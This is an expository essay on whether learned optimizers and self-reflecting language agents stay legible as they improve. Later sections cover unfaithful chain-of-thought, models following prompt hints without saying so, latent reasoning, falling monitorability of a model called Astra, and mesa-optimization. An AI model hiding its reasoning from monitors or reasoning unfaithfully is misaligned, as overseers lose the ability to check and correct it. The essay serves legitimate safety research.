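One reason to expect a trade-off is that the outer loop rewards only performance. If a convoluted rule does slightly better than a simple one, training moves towards the convoluted rule, and if they do equally well, nothing in the objective favours the simple one. A learned rule can also use more information than people can easily track. Adam, the optimizer most people use to train neural networks, keeps two running averages for each weight, while a learned optimizer may receive twenty quantities for each weight and carry dozens more from step to step. These quantities need not correspond to concepts people already have. With DiscoRL, for example, people had to run experiments to find out what the agents were predicting.

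A good rule has to suit its problem, and the problem may leave little choice of rule. For coins with uniformly random biases, no predictor does better on average than $(h+1)/(n+2)$, where $h$ is the number of heads in $n$ flips. A network that improves at this task must therefore give answers closer to this formula, which statisticians have long known.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained ten LSTMs on each of ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems, all with known optimal solutions. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training, but by the end all of them behaved almost exactly like the optimal procedure. On these tasks, the networks' behaviour became easier to predict as they became more efficient learners.

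The internal states matched less well. For each task, the researchers trained a small network to translate the LSTM's state into the state of the optimal procedure, which for coins is a count of heads and tails. They trained another to translate the other way. Translating into counts worked well, in that the translated states led to nearly the right outputs. Translating from counts was often less accurate, probably because the LSTM keeps more information than it needs, such as the order of the tosses. If so, part of what makes the network hard to read is waste, and a network that stored only what the task requires would be easier to follow. (A good translation is weak evidence by itself. On bandit problems, the states of untrained networks translated about as well, since a large random network gives almost every history its own state, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from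 that.)

This reply works best where people already know the optimum. Nobody knows the best way to train a neural network or to learn a new video game, so a better rule for these problems could look less like familiar mathematics. Chess, which people have not solved, offers some evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examines Google DeepMind's program, which mastered chess through self-play. Probes found many human chess concepts in its network, although it was trained without human games. But a probe for a human concept can only detect what the network has in common with people, so these results don't show how much else the network has learned.

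Cammarata gives a more general reason for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network. Cammarata reports that they can interpret 99–100% of them after architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. In that case, changes made to improve performance also made the network easier to interpret. But people would still have to work out what learning procedure the neurons carry out together, even if they could interpret each neuron.

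### Inside four learned optimizers

The most detailed study of a learned update rule is by Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Their optimizer is a recurrent network that handles each weight $x$ separately. At step $k$ it receives only the gradient $g^k$ for that weight, updates its state $h$, and changes the weight:

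$$h^{k+1}=F(h^k,g^k),\qquad x^{k+1}=x^k+w^{\top}h^{k+1}.$$

The outer loop trains both $F$ and the readout $w$. Momentum, a standard hand-written method, has the same form, but its state is a single number, updated by $h\leftarrow\beta h+g$. The learned state has many numbers, and $F$ can combine them in complicated ways.

The researchers trained one kind of optimizer on each of four tasks:

- random linear regression problems;
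- the Rosenbrock function, a curved valley that people often use to test optimizers;
- training a network with 8,577 weights to separate two crescents of points;
- training a network with 82,250 weights to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST data).

On each task, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, Adam and RMSProp, even though the researchers had chosen the settings of each standard method from 2,500 random combinations. An optimizer that reduces the loss early does better on this measure. On linear regression, momentum was still reducing the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had reduced it more at the beginning.

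To explain the advantage, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the gradient is zero. Close to a fixed point $h^*$, a simple linear formula approximates $F$:

$$h^{k+1}\approx h^*+J\,(h^k-h^*)+b\,g^k.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a small displacement from $h^*$ carries over to the next step, and $b$ describes how the gradient enters. In the right coordinates, the displacement splits into independent parts $v_j$. Leaving out a constant, each follows

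$$v_j^{k+1}=\beta_jv_j^k+\alpha_jg^k,$$

where $\beta_j$ is an eigenvalue of $J$. This is the momentum formula again, with $\alpha_j$ as the learning rate. If $\beta_j=0.9$ and $\alpha_j=1$, a gradient of 1 adds 1 to $v_j$ immediately, and 0.9, 0.81 and so on remain after further steps. About 0.35 is left after ten steps. The whole series adds up to $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so an eigenvalue of 0.9 acts as a memory of about ten steps, and one of 0.99 as a memory of about a hundred.

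In one optimizer that the researchers trained on linear regression, a single eigenvalue stood out. That eigenvalue and its learning rate matched the optimal settings for momentum, which people can calculate for this task. When the researchers ran only the part of the optimizer associated with that eigenvalue, it behaved almost exactly like the whole. The outer loop had produced momentum, a procedure that people can specify with two numbers.

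With more training, this optimizer started to outperform momentum even at momentum's best settings, so two numbers could no longer describe it fully. In this case, greater efficiency did require a longer description, though people might still have been able to follow it.

The final optimizers combined momentum with several other mechanisms. Maheswaranathan and colleagues identified these mechanisms by plotting the change in a weight against the gradient, holding the optimizer's state fixed for each curve. The slope of each curve is the effective learning rate.

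**Gradient clipping.** The curve flattens for large gradients, so a very steep loss cannot cause a huge step. The Rosenbrock optimizer used this heavily, while the regression optimizer used it very little.

**Learning-rate schedules.** On regression and MNIST, the state kept changing even when the gradient was zero, and these changes first raised and then lowered the learning rate. Engineers often program such schedules by hand.

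A series of large gradients lowers the learning rate by pushing the state to a region where the curve is less steep. RMSProp has a similar effect but works differently, so this mechanism for learning-rate adaptation was new.

The optimizer for the largest task, MNIST, was also the hardest to explain. Its momentum was spread over several eigenvalues, and its state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points rather than at a single one. Its learning rates differed between layers and between types of weight, but the researchers could show only a correlation there. For large gradients, its curve bent back instead of just flattening, so a larger gradient led to a smaller step. This happened in several training runs, and the researchers did not know what purpose it served, if any. They also had no overall explanation of how the mechanisms work together.

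These results partly support both sides. The optimizers mostly used familiar techniques that nobody had built in, but the explanation became less complete as the task grew. There were only four tasks, and they differ in many ways, so we cannot tell whether better performance was the reason. The optimizers also had just one input, so the experiments do not test what happens when a rule has many.

### Turning a learned rule into a formula

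In one case, people replaced a learned rule with a formula that works just as well. They started from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change an agent's behaviour. For each action, PPO uses the ratio $r$, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage $A$, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO raises the action's probability if $A$ is positive and lowers it if $A$ is negative, but the incentive disappears once $r$ passes a limit, such as 1.2 when rising or 0.8 when falling.

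In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Chris Lu and colleagues replaced this limit with a penalty that a small neural network computes. They required the penalty never to be negative, and to have zero value and zero slope at $r=1$. In theory, any rule that meets these conditions keeps improving the agent. The outer loop trained the network on a single task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), also outperformed PPO on other simulated robots.

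All of the network's inputs were functions of $r$ and $A$, so the researchers could draw the whole rule as a picture with two axes. They write that they kept the inputs few partly because a large number would have made the rule hard to analyse. Two features stood out in the picture, and the researchers wrote a formula for the penalty that reproduces both:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\ (r-1)A-2\tanh\tfrac{(r-1)A}{2}\big)&A\ge 0\\[4pt]\max\big(0,\ A\log r-0.6\tanh\tfrac{A\log r}{0.6}\big)&A<0.\end{cases}$$

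The algorithm with this formula is called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). Its differences from PPO are easy to calculate. For an action with an advantage of 1, PPO no longer pushes the probability up at $r=1.5$, while DPO still does so with 94% of its initial strength, falling to 42% at $r=3$. For an advantage of −1, DPO pushes the probability down until it reaches about 56% of its old value. Below that, DPO pushes it back up, which keeps the agent from abandoning an action after a few bad results. Both features keep the agent's choices more varied, which helps it explore.

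DPO performed as well as LPO. The plot of LPO also showed sharp spikes near $r=1$, which the researchers left out of the formula because adding them did not help. They suspect the spikes are side effects of how the network represents the rule. People could therefore state the useful part of this rule in two lines without losing performance.

The result depends on choices people made beforehand. The rule has only two underlying inputs, and the outer loop started close to PPO. When Lu and colleagues started the outer loop from scratch, the resulting rule had a limit like PPO's only for negative advantages, and it performed much worse than LPO. So LPO's resemblance to a known algorithm comes partly from its starting point and is only partly evidence that good rules converge.

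### Five ways to obtain a rule

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares readable and unreadable rules more systematically. It covers five learned rules that use different amounts of information.

| Rule | What it replaces | Inputs | Memory of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | PPO's limit on change | functions of $r$ and $A$ | none |
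| No Features | the optimizer | 8 | none |
| OPEN, feed-forward | the optimizer | 20 | none |
| OPEN, recurrent | the optimizer | 20 | the whole training run |
| LPG | the whole update rule | 19 | 20 steps |

The No Features optimizer receives the weight, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. OPEN also receives inputs such as how far training has progressed, how deep the weight is in the network, and whether the neuron it feeds has become inactive. The researchers obtained versions of these rules in up to five ways.

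1. Black-box learning trains a neural network to be the rule.
2. Same-size distillation trains a second network of the same size to imitate the first.
3. Smaller distillation does the same with layers half as wide.
4. Symbolic distillation searches for a formula that gives the same outputs as the network.
5. In language-model proposal, OpenAI's o3-mini receives a rule that people wrote, proposes changes to it as code, sees how well each version performs, and tries again.

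They left out a sixth option, searching for formulas directly by testing each one in training. Such a search found Lion, an optimizer with a short written formula, but it took 30,000 evaluations. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation means training an agent in a simulated environment, so a search like this would take too much computation.

No method was best for every rule. For LPO, the distilled versions, including the formulas, did about as well as the original network. The language model's rules did worse in the training environments but best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For No Features, the language model's rules did best by a wide margin in both training and new environments. For feed-forward OPEN, which has 20 inputs, only neural networks worked; the formulas and the language model's rules failed badly. For recurrent OPEN, the language model produced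 a slight variation on Adam, which did better than the neural network in new environments but worse in training ones. LPG had no language-model version because the researchers knew of no suitable hand-written rule to start it from. They did not look for formulas for either recurrent rule because memory adds too many variables.

Goldie and colleagues summarise the methods as follows. Scalability here means how well a method copes with many inputs and long memory.

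| Method | Extra experience needed | Training | Speed in use | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | high | slow | slow | bad | best |
| Same-size distillation | none | slow | slow | bad | good |
| Smaller distillation | none | medium | medium | bad | good |
| Symbolic distillation | none | medium to slow | fast | medium | bad |
| Language-model proposal | low | fast | fast | good | medium |

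The method that scales best produces some of the hardest rules to read, as the argument for a trade-off predicts. But the table doesn't show that efficiency itself makes rules hard to read. For No Features, the language model's readable rules performed best, although the formulas did poorly, and both kinds of readable rule run faster than neural networks. The unreadable rules had a clear advantage when there were many inputs to combine, where the readable methods produced no competitive rule. A rule may be hard to read more because of how much information it uses than because of how well it performs.

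The interpretability column also rests on the researchers' own judgement, and they did not ask anyone to predict what a rule would do. They trained each rule only once, so a lucky or unlucky run could have changed the ranking. The language model's optimizers also had the advantage of a learning rate that people had tuned for each test environment.

### Why formulas run out

Symbolic distillation represents a formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the ends of the branches and operations such as addition where branches meet. A program changes and recombines these trees, keeping those that best match the network's outputs. This works well with two variables, but the number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size.

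Symbolic distillation is much harder when the learned rule has memory, because the rule's output depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones. The usual solution is to treat each input at each recent step as a separate variable. With a window of 20 steps, LPG's 19 inputs become 380 variables, and OPEN would have 400. A formula that used each of the 380 variables once and combined them two at a time would need 759 nodes. In the experiments without memory, the search allowed at most 60 nodes, enough for about 30 variables. Goldie and colleagues therefore did not try to distill the recurrent rules.

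A recurrent rule may still have a short description. Momentum, for example, would look complicated in a window of 20 steps, as a sum of 20 gradients with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. With a state variable $v$, it is the single line $v\leftarrow0.9v+g$, where $g$ is the current gradient. A search that also looked for good state variables might find short formulas where the window method cannot. The eigenvalue analysis found such a variable by other means.

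The formulas the search did find show that a short formula isn't necessarily legible. One for the No Features optimizer contains $\sin(\cos(\max(0,-0.06)))$, a roundabout way of writing 0.84. For feed-forward OPEN, the search on the robot task produced a formula that changes every weight by nearly the same small amount, plus some random noise, and does not use the current gradient. This rule is easy to understand after a little algebra, but it is useless. A fair comparison therefore has to check that the readable version still does what the original did.

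### Rules that language models write

Code from a language model comes with names and comments, and people can use it to predict behaviour. For example, o3-mini proposed this penalty as a replacement for LPO's:

$$\max\Big(0,\ A\Big[\tfrac{x^2}{2}-\log\big(1+\tfrac{x^2}{2}\big)\Big]\Big),\qquad x=\frac{\log r}{\epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is PPO's limit on change, such as 0.2. The expression in square brackets is never negative, so the penalty is zero whenever $A$ is negative. The rule therefore does not limit how far an update can lower the probability of an action that did worse than expected. PPO does limit this, and DPO even pushes the probability back up. People can see this difference before running the rule, which is what legibility requires.

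The comments are less reliable than the code. In a No Features optimizer, o3-mini used a running average with the setting 0.999 and described it in a comment as "very long-term momentum". But the prompt had defined this average as 99.9% of the latest gradient plus 0.1% of the old average, which would retain almost nothing from earlier gradients. Either the prompt or the comment must be wrong, and a reader who trusts the comment might misunderstand the rule.

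o3-mini dates from early 2025, and much of the code it wrote for OPEN produced errors. Current models are far more capable and might well make use of all 20 inputs, but nobody seems to have repeated the five-way comparison with them. Two projects from 2026 come closest. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models (2026)* describes a search over complete update rules in the form of code, with the agent's architecture and optimizer held fixed. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, had a language model rewrite up to five parts of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, first one at a time and then together.

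The rewritten programs in *RLDiscover* scored higher than the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was between 32% and 84%, depending on the algorithm. The search also improved all nine of the stronger open-source programs it started from, but with a median gain of only 2.6%. Individual results are noisy, and one program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three runs on the same task.

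Separate searches often made the same changes. In 21 of 22 winning programs for two of the algorithms, the search had replaced the squared error in the agent's value predictions with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. With squared error, a mistake of 10 counts a hundred times as much as a mistake of 1, so a few bad predictions can dominate an update. These losses were already known, and the language model that proposed the changes was presumably trained on text about them, so the searches were not fully independent.

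Reading the code also helped the researchers find a fault in the search. On one robot task, the search had improved the score by only 1.4%. The researchers could not tell from the score alone whether the task was hard or the search was poor. But the winning program still had three of its original parts and the plain squared error that nearly all the others had dropped, which suggested that the search had not explored enough. A new search that started from a better program improved the score by 27.3%.

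Li and colleagues measured these gains against hand-written programs, so we can't tell whether a neural network trained on the same tasks would have found something better and less readable. Still, the results show that rules can improve considerably and remain readable, at least when a language model writes them as code.

### Can people learn what a system has learned?

People may be able to learn a procedure from examples even if nobody can put it into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

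They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and looked for directions that distinguish the moves AlphaZero prefers from those it considers and rejects. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. For each concept, they chose positions in which it matters and used them as puzzles. The grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play.

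| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. But no comparison group practised on other puzzles, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility but think it less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept.

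The players learned to predict some of AlphaZero's moves without anyone telling them what the concepts were. In one position illustrating a concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move so that it can sacrifice its queen a few moves later. In another position for the same concept, it plays a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers say it is not clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap (2023)*, also describes a failure with a concept that involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one position before training missed it in another afterwards.

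Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine's book excerpt, reports that it is hard to judge how complete the players' understanding was. It also reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects that computers will, probably soon, find solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn thinks that other tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break these solutions into manageable pieces.

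AlphaZero learned its chess concepts, but people wrote the algorithm it used to learn them. The same teaching method could also be used on a learning procedure that was itself learned, such as a learned optimizer. People would see examples of the optimizer's inputs and steps, then try to predict its steps in new cases. If they succeeded but couldn't explain how, the procedure would meet half of the definition of legibility.

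### What a direct test would measure

No published study seems to have tested directly whether more efficient learned procedures are harder to follow. A test would need procedures that differ in efficiency but are otherwise as similar as possible, such as copies of the same learned optimizer from different stages of training. The more efficient procedure would be the one that reaches a given loss on new tasks in fewer steps. *DiscoGen (2026)*, a program that generates algorithm-discovery problems, could supply these tasks, since it hides its test data during the search.

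To measure legibility, researchers would give one group of people a fixed amount of time to study each rule and write an account of it. Another group would use only that account to predict the rule's updates for new inputs, including some unlike those in training. The score should be how much more accurate their predictions are than a simple guess, such as assuming the rule is ordinary momentum. Otherwise, a rule that usually behaves like momentum would seem legible even if nobody understood what it does in other cases.

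An experiment should vary the number of inputs and the size of the state separately from efficiency. Worse predictions for more efficient rules, with inputs and state size held fixed, would support the argument for a trade-off. If predictions got worse only with more inputs or a larger state, designers could keep rules legible by limiting these, as Lu and colleagues did, but would have to find out how much this reduces performance. Each condition would also need several training runs, since the study by Goldie and colleagues had only one.

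The regression optimizer that first matched momentum and then overtook it would be an easy place to start. It had one input and the same number of units throughout, and the code for training such optimizers is public. Researchers could describe it with two numbers at the point where it matches momentum, then measure how quickly predictions from that description become inaccurate as the optimizer improves, and how much longer the description must be to make them accurate again.

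## Can people follow the learning that language models do in written text?

Language models that work on long tasks can also learn by writing. They reason in sentences before they act, record what went wrong, and reread their notes before trying again. Because the notes are in ordinary language, this learning should be easier to follow than learning stored in weights or activations.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, which is the code that builds each prompt, runs tools for the model and tracks what has happened. The harness can put old notes into new prompts, which gives a model with fixed weights a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model comments on each attempt and sees these comments when it tries again, but Reflexion does not train the model to write helpful comments.

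### Rewarding success over several attempts

Standard reinforcement learning treats every attempt separately. An attempt that fails but reveals something useful earns nothing, so training doesn't reward the agent for exploring. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same problem, each from the same starting state. After each failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The next prompt contains the earlier attempts and the reflections.

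If $g^{(n)}$ is the reward from attempt $n$, the outer loop credits that attempt with

$$G^{(n)}=g^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}g^{(m)},$$

leaving out a further discount within each attempt. With the default $\gamma=0.6$, a failure followed by a success earns 0.6 instead of nothing. The reward from the next attempt also trains the agent to write better reflections. This is the scheme that Duan and colleagues used for recurrent networks, except that text now carries what the agent has learned.

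The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the puzzle Sokoban, the game MineSweeper and a simulated online shop called Webshop. They compared LaMer with prompting methods and with several reinforcement learning algorithms that used the same number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within one and within three attempts. GiGPO was the strongest of the standard algorithms.

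| Task | Reflexion, 1 | Reflexion, 3 | GiGPO, 1 | GiGPO, 3 | LaMer, 1 | LaMer, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.4 | 12.1 | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 5.5 | 9.8 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 2.7 | 3.5 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt and much better by the third. The objective rewards this trade-off. On MineSweeper, LaMer solves 66.4% of the problems within two attempts, and GiGPO solves 54.9%. If a success counts as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer's average score is $0.441+0.6\cdot0.223+0.36\cdot0.080\approx0.60$, while GiGPO's is about 0.54.

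Some of what the agent learned carried over to new kinds of task. In a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for standard reinforcement learning. At putting away two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. On the hardest Sokoban and MineSweeper boards, LaMer's lead shrank to about 10 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Training took about twice as long as standard reinforcement learning because LaMer's attempts have to run one after another.

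Other papers apply the idea to different tasks. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes agents that learn to write useful reflections between searches, and reports that they beat earlier methods on questions that require several facts. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model reads a batch of a second model's attempts and writes a better system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) for the second model. The researchers tested the prompt-writing model on types of tasks it had not been trained on.

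### What the notes make visible

Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent could see of its earlier attempts. When it saw only the full record, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban problems, 69.5% of MineSweeper problems and 89.3% of Webshop problems within three attempts. When it saw only its reflections, it solved 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, which was better than when it saw both. The researchers suspect that the reflections give more focused guidance because they are short.

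When only the reflections carry over, the learning is easier to follow, because one attempt can affect the next only through text that a person can read, edit or delete. With the coin-flipping network, by contrast, a person had to decode its activations or redo the calculation from the flips to find out what it had learned about a coin.

But the notes show only what the agent learned on one occasion. The weights still determine what it tries first, what it writes down and how a note changes its next move. A note might read "the top left corner is dangerous, start from the right", but nobody could tell from it why the agent explored that corner or whether it would do so on a larger board. The note also doesn't have to be correct. The outer loop rewards success on the next attempt, so a sound plan with a mistaken explanation gets the same reward as one with a correct explanation.

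### When the writing leaves out the reason

There is more doubt about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before a single answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises two tests. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same, so it cannot have depended on those written steps. Others put a hint to a particular answer in the prompt, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In these cases the written reasoning was not what researchers call faithful, because it did not reflect what led to the answer.

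Faithfulness also depends on the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. The study used only one kind of hint. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), two groups found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. But Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

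One reason to trust the notes a model writes between attempts more than its reasoning within an attempt is that the model needs them. If the harness starts each attempt with a fresh prompt that contains only notes, the model has no other access to what happened before. Within an attempt, each new token can draw on the activations at every earlier position as well as the text, so an intermediate result can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

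Models have recently become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models. AISI gave Astra competition mathematics problems to solve without written reasoning. It measured difficulty as a time horizon, which is roughly how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also asked both models to write their reasoning under a constraint. Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%, though compliance fell sharply for longer reasoning.

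These tests measure only what Astra can leave out of its written reasoning, which may be more than it leaves out in practice. AISI had limited time and warned that the time horizon may be too high if similar problems were in the training data. Still, when a problem takes people twenty minutes, readers can no longer assume that the model needed the steps it wrote.

Better text prediction seems to be one reason models can reason without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at this. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link. These findings support the suspicion that progress makes systems harder to follow, while the work on learned optimizers gave only mixed evidence for it.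 However, the findings concern reasoning in general, and none of these studies compared the notes of more and less efficient learners.

### Reasoning that moves away from ordinary language

Even complete reasoning is of little use if people cannot read it. The outer loop in LaMer, like much other training of reasoning models, rewards success, so the objective does not require full sentences or words with their usual meanings. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally understand it, but phrases with no clear meaning are more common than before. AISI expects some of these would make sense to a reader who knew the context.

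Those tests covered single exchanges. AISI has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in later turns of a long task, when an agent would have learned the most from its own experience. Outsiders also may not see the raw reasoning. The interface AISI used supplied summaries, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

A more radical step is to stop writing. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are vectors, not words. A standard model turns its final activations at each position into probabilities for the next token, picks one token, and starts from there. Coconut, a method introduced by Hao and colleagues, skips the choice and feeds the activations straight back in as the next input:

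$$h_t=F_\theta(x,e_1,\dots,e_t),\qquad e_{t+1}=h_t.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $F_\theta$ is the model, and each $e$ is a "continuous thought". After a fixed number of these, the model goes back to writing and gives its answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how Coconut's training starts from written reasoning and replaces it with vectors one section at a time. CODI, a related method, trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

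Reasoning in vectors is efficient because a few vectors can replace a long chain of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing one token conveys at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 64,000 bits, although a model can probably use only a small part of that. The model also doesn't have to choose one word when several continuations are still possible. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) attributes both the efficiency and the safety concern to the vectors existing only inside the model, with no text attached. A reader sees only the question and the answer, and can't check the steps between them line by line as they could with a written chain.

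Researchers can still study the vectors with the methods they use on other activations. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that the vectors contain meaningful reasoning steps. Its evidence includes results from probes, as well as interventions that improved the reasoning of models with up to 8 billion weights without changing those weights. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee in which a probe detected bad reasoning in a model like Coconut even when the output looked fine. But researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect, while people reading a written chain can notice something unexpected.

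*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) proposes training models to explain their latent reasoning in words. It also points out that people can write correct reasoning steps for a model to learn from, but nobody can write down the correct vectors. Like chains of thought, the explanations may not describe the model's actual reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* repeats Šekrst's warning that people treat text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although the training does not justify this.

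It is unclear whether the leading models will move to latent reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) argues that pulling a model away from language would take a lot of optimization pressure, because basic training on text makes written reasoning work so well. A partial move is easier, such as to a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token and so does more computation between words. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause the drop in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning. In November, though, the company wrote that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning.

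### The case for keeping reasoning readable

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for protecting written reasoning because people can search it for signs that a system intends to misbehave, which they cannot do with most other internal computation. The researchers accept that this method, like every other known method, misses some misbehaviour. Because the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, they ask developers to consider how each design decision affects it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

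Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A monitor only has to detect a particular property, such as an intention to cheat, and the text can reveal this without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. People need a more accurate description to follow what an agent has learned, so a model could be easy to monitor and still learn in a way that nobody can reconstruct from its notes.

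Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It called preserving monitorability a core goal, but said the results show a need to check models in ways that do not rely on their written reasoning. According to The Stack, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now". A colleague, Micah Carroll, called for shared limits so that companies do not compete by giving up readability.

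By November, OpenAI expected its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they became more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to draganover, Anthropic and OpenAI are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that commercial and technical pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models through their reasoning. It also accepts that developers might sometimes have to sacrifice readability, for instance if rewarding good reasoning steps made models safer but their reasoning less informative.

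Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for how informative it is about the model's own output. If a model gives answers A and B equally often, reasoning that settles which one will follow provides one bit of information, and reasoning that fits both provides none. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less monitorable, in one case by compressing it, and the extra stage improved monitorability in all three. A private code could predict the answer as well as ordinary language and earn the same reward, so someone would still have to check that people can read the reasoning.

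## What would an unreadable inner learner change for safety?

Readability alone does not determine whether a learning procedure is safe. Concern about unreadable learners rests on two arguments. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training could produce a system that pursues a goal its designers did not choose. The second argument is narrower and does not depend on the system's goals. If a system keeps learning after release by a rule that nobody can state, tests before release may not show how it will behave later.

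### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do this.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. In the paper's terms, it is the base optimizer, and if the network it produces also searches, for instance through possible plans, that network is a mesa-optimizer. Mesa-optimization occurs when people train a network for a task other than optimization and the network solves it by optimizing. This excludes the learned optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed, which people deliberately trained to optimize.

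The paper gives a simple model of when this would pay off. Suppose training can spend $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. There are $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Finding an algorithm that does $x$ bits of optimization every time it runs costs $f(x)$ bits, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. Each situation then benefits from a total of

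$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

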